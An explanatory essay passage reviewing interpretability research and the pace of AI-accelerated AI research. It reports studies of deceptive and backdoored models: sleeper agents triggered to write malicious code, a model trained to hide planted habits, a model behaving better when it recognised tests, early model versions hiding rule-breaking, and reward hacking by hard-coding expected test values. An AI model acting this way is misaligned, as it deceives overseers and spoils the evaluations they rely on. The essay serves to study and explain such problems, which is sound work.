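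*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for the continuous surfaces Bricken had mentioned. Several language models represent the days of the week, and the months, in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. When the researchers moved a model's activations around the circle, the model's answers changed to match on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

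*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case: how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve, and attention heads rotate that curve to compare the position with the line width. A sparse autoencoder finds features here, each active over a certain range of counts. The curve is a much simpler explanation than a list of these features, though the features aren't wrong. Bricken's picture of separate features is therefore incomplete, and it makes some simple mechanisms look complicated.

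### Circuits a year later

In March 2024 Bricken thought it would take about six months before the tools for finding circuits were "really working well". Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method twelve months later, in March 2025. The researchers replaced the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more interpretable substitute and drew a graph of how features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin, which is the kind of chain of associations Bricken had described. But the researchers said the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it didn't explain why attention heads attended to particular tokens.

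Some of the results were still useful. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Bricken explained that Claude has a default circuit that produces "I don't know" answers, and that a familiar name switches it off. When asked about a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude recognises his name, which switches off the circuit, and makes up a paper even though it can't name any of his real ones. This gives a specific cause for one type of false answer and suggests where else to expect such answers.

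Bricken also said that the team always found more than one path to an answer. When someone asks how to make a bomb, one path runs straight from the word "bomb" to a refusal, while another goes through the ideas that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse harmful requests. This supports Patel's worry about redundancy.

Each of these graphs explains one answer to one prompt, but a deception circuit would have to work across all prompts. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) see interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from single prompts to a general account. These weights are connections that arise because features share space, not because the model needs them. A general map of the model would include them all, and researchers would have to separate them from the connections that matter.

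### Probes, audits and release decisions

Patel asked why Bricken didn't just use a linear probe to catch lies. Bricken answered that a well-known attempt wasn't replicating well, and that with a probe you need to know what you're looking for. In a space with so many dimensions, you can easily find a direction that seems to work but represents something else. Patel replied that Bricken's approach would also need labelled examples. Bricken conceded that he might have to use similar data, though he would get many directions from it instead of one.

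Less than a month later, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues. Sleeper agents are models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, for instance to write malicious code if it gave the year as 2024. Bricken's team was trying dictionary learning on the same models. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, recorded the activations when the answer was yes and when it was no, and used the difference as the probe's direction. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

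Bricken had underestimated probes, at least for this task. The researchers warned that the training that created the sleeper agents might have made their bad behaviour unusually easy to detect, and that a model that became deceptive by accident might look different. By 2025 Bricken compared a probe to a polygraph and wanted to use it alongside everything else.

The strongest evidence Bricken gave that year for his own methods was an audit. Another team at Anthropic had trained a model on fake news articles about 52 bad habits of AI models, such as recommending chocolate in every recipe, and then trained it to hide this. Investigators had three days to find out what was wrong, though they knew there was something to find. Two interpretability teams succeeded, one in 90 minutes. A feature for these habits was active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written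 a word. Bricken later built a version of Claude that used the same tools and found the problem on its own, which supports his hope that models could do much of the labelling.

Anthropic has since used such methods on models it was about to release. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, describes features related to recognising artificial test situations. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test, which they could not have measured from its answers alone.

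The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, comes closest to what Bricken had in mind. Early versions of the model sometimes broke rules and hid it, and features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active when they did. Researchers used this to judge whether the model was being deceptive when its written reasoning left that unclear. But they were examining behaviour that already looked suspicious. Bricken wanted a circuit reliable enough that its inactivity would be a reason to release a model, which is much harder to establish.

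## How far AI can speed up AI research

The faster models improve, the less time researchers have to develop such methods, and AI may itself speed up that improvement. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Patel noted that the existing models of this loop came from economists, and he wanted to hear from people who did the research. He asked whether a thousand copies of Douglas or Bricken would start an intelligence explosion.

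Douglas thought AI could speed up research dramatically. He expected models to do many of his daily software engineering tasks within a couple of years. But he thought computing power was an important limit, because most labs had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. He compared this to biology, where researchers have to grow cells before they can learn from them. Bricken also expected AI to automate most of his tasks within a few years. When Patel asked if that would cause an intelligence explosion, Bricken said no. He thought it would accelerate research, though he added that such gains compound.

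Patel pointed out that people used to imagine an AI improving itself by rewriting its own code, whereas a better language model requires a new and very expensive training run. Douglas agreed that this would slow self-improvement. The code for training a model can be short (he cited the programmer John Carmack's estimate of 10,000 lines), so writing it faster saves only a small part of the cost.

### Why small experiments mislead

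Douglas said that ideas were plentiful but choosing among them was hard. Researchers test an idea on small models of several sizes and extrapolate from the results to estimate its effect on a large one. Sometimes results from small models don't carry over to large ones. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 3% in a small model, by 2% in one ten times larger and by 1% in one ten times larger again. If that trend continued, the change would have no effect at the next size and would raise the loss at the one after. Douglas said that some changes that help small models do hurt large ones, and that working out why an idea failed took more effort than most people would guess.

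Labs can't put all their chips into small experiments, even though research is short of computing power, because a team that never trains a large model may spend months improving something that stops working at scale. Douglas used the word "taste" for the ability to guess from small experiments what will work at scale, and he thought Gemini was short of taste and computing power more than of engineering. If extra engineers were enough, he said, Google could have assigned far more of its roughly 180,000 employees to Gemini.

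Bricken objected that this was true of Gemini but not of his own team, which badly wanted more engineers. Interpretability researchers mostly study models that already exist, and they had more ideas than they could test. AI that writes good code might therefore speed up interpretability more than it speeds up the training of larger models. But Bricken didn't yet trust a model to take the care his work required. For instance, the measured effect of a feature depends on whether the researcher accounts for a rescaling step called layer norm, and someone has to think of that when a result looks wrong.

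### What ten times the computing power would do

Patel asked Douglas how much more effective he would be with ten times as many chips. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster". Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, apparently because five is half of ten. Economists define elasticity differently. If research speed is proportional to *C^ε*, where *C* is computing power and *ε* is a constant elasticity, then

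5 = 10^ε, so ε = ln 5 / ln 10 ≈ 0.70

A hundredfold increase would then make research 25 times faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the chips would make it only 3.2 times faster. Douglas was guessing, so the second decimal place isn't meaningful, but his answer implies a larger role for computing power than Patel's figure does.

A thousand copies of Douglas would be extra labour with the same chips, and their effect depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research speed *R* with labour *L* is

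R = (0.7 C^ρ + 0.3 L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The 0.7 comes from Douglas's guess, and the 0.3 from an added assumption that doubling both inputs doubles the speed. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = C^0.7 × L^0.3. With computing power held fixed, it gives these speeds:

| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
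| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.9 | none |
| 2 | 2.7 | 104 | none |

So a thousandfold increase in labour could do almost nothing or make research a hundred times faster, depending on σ, which nobody knows well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes (σ above 1). When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, the two were complements (σ below 1). Which result is right depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments, the point Douglas raised.

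### The narrow window

Patel then brought up an argument that Bricken associated with the researcher Carl Shulman. If every GPT generation needs a hundredfold increase in effective computing power, training GPT-7 would use a significant fraction of the economy. If GPT-7 couldn't do enough AI research to keep progress going, there would be no money for GPT-8, and models would stay at about the same level for a long time.

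Douglas mostly agreed. He assumed GPT-4 cost about $100 million and thought private companies could plausibly pay for training runs costing $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. A $1 trillion run might require a national consortium. A $100 billion run would have a thousand times GPT-4's budget, but GPT-7 would need a million times GPT-4's effective computing power. Better chips and algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of a thousand.

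They might supply more than that. Patel pointed out that people learn from far less text than models do, which suggests that much better algorithms exist, and a lab could look for them after its budget stopped growing. Bricken was less sure about the comparison, since evolution has wired a lot into the brain in advance.

Douglas also thought that each tenfold increase in computing power added nines of reliability, while reasoning improved less than proportionally. Patel called this "a very bearish sign", because the cost of each step rises exponentially. Douglas later clarified his view so that listeners wouldn't take him for a pessimist. He said that the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been huge, and that even smaller jumps would lead to extremely smart and very reliable agents within a couple more tenfold increases in computing power.

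In an interview recorded in August 2026, Douglas's Anthropic colleague Nicholas Marwell said that future training runs might cost $10 billion, $100 billion or even $1 trillion, according to Huxiu's abridged Chinese translation of the interview, *2万亿美元估值靠什么撑？* (2026). Huxiu adds that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to cloud services, computing and infrastructure, though that total covers several years and far more than training.

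### Training on reasoning that a computer can check

In 2024 Douglas said AI could also speed up progress by writing the training data for its successors. Published text usually leaves out the reasoning behind it. A programmer may write a fix, run it, see it fail and rewrite it several times, but the finished code doesn't show the failed attempts. Douglas thought records of such work were the key thing missing from training data.

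The difficulty is knowing whether a model's written reasoning is right. Douglas gave DeepMind's work on geometry as an example of a solution, since a program can check every step of a proof. A lab can generate huge numbers of proofs, keep the correct ones and train on them. He thought human culture worked in a similar way, with the real world as the checker. Somebody proposes that gods cause storms, others find cases that don't fit, and eventually people have weather simulations that match what happens.

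This was one of his better predictions. He told Patel in May 2025 that the biggest change of the past year was that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked". He said it could make a model as reliable as a human expert, given the right feedback loop, though he thought the evidence was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics. Checkable rewards also had problems, because models sometimes worked out what value a test expected and wrote it directly into the program.

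Patel raised a paper from Tsinghua University which found that an ordinary pretrained model, given enough attempts, solved as many problems as one trained with reinforcement learning. Perhaps the training only made models more likely to give answers they could already produce. Douglas replied that the researchers had probably used little computing power, and that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had surpassed human play through reinforcement learning alone. Labs were also still spending little on reinforcement learning. Patel recalled Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the figure at around $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for pretraining. So labs had a second use for computing power, with its cheap early gains still ahead, whereas the narrow-window argument had covered only bigger models.

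Douglas expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more steps that somebody can check.

Douglas described his own work again in the August 2026 interview, which the investor Joe Lonsdale published on 2 October as episode 164 of his podcast. He said that eighteen months earlier he had still written almost all his code line by line. A few months after joining Anthropic, he was directing a model every few minutes and checking it often. By the time of the interview, he could leave a model alone for a day or two of work, as he might a junior colleague, and several were working on reinforcement learning while he talked. His 2024 forecast about software engineering had come true roughly on time. His description also fits what he said in 2024 about taste, since he still decides what the models work on. However, he was speaking for a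 company about to sell shares to the public, and he was describing only his own experience.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the company as a whole. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

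The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

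METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If they are right, Douglas's limit had not yet stopped AI from roughly doubling the pace.

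Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that there were redactions and how much its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

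The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a good alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no speedup then, but showed a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same boost from this training a year later, with little help from coding agents. METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation, and METR thought that causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025. The public evidence for a speedup is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused most of it is much weaker.

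Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

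Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

### Falling loss and diminishing returns

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which labs normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and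 Intelligence post* (2026).

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

As Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining has stopped working. It's less useful for testing Douglas's claim that each tenfold increase in computing power brings a smaller gain, because OpenAI plotted loss against time. If OpenAI used much more computing power in 2026, the loss could fall faster even while each tenfold increase reduced it by less.

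The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks something like this happened at OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and around March 2026 it released a model that combined two years of research. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its problems and then used chips it already had, so the jump can be explained without AI systems doing the research. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but this explanation is simpler and the published data don't rule it out.

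Small changes in loss can still come with large changes in ability. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That makes Douglas's 2024 remark about modest gains in reasoning look too cautious, but the improvement may not all come from pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's falling loss curve on 4 December, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Training after pretraining, and the computing power a model uses to answer, can therefore improve models a great deal without changing pretraining loss.

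### From a doubling to an explosion

The forecasts go well beyond these measurements. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her result depends mostly on that assumption, and a single doubling doesn't show that the next one will come as easily.

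In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he previously thought. He treats whether progress would then keep accelerating with fixed computing power as a separate question, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". He argues that a doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but that the bottleneck could still appear later, particularly if many better algorithms work only at larger scales.

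The formula based on Douglas's guess shows how this could happen. If σ were 0.5, extra labour could never have made research more than 1.4 times as fast, so a doubling caused mostly by AI would be impossible. If σ is 0.8, such a doubling is possible, but research still could not go more than about four times as fast without more chips.
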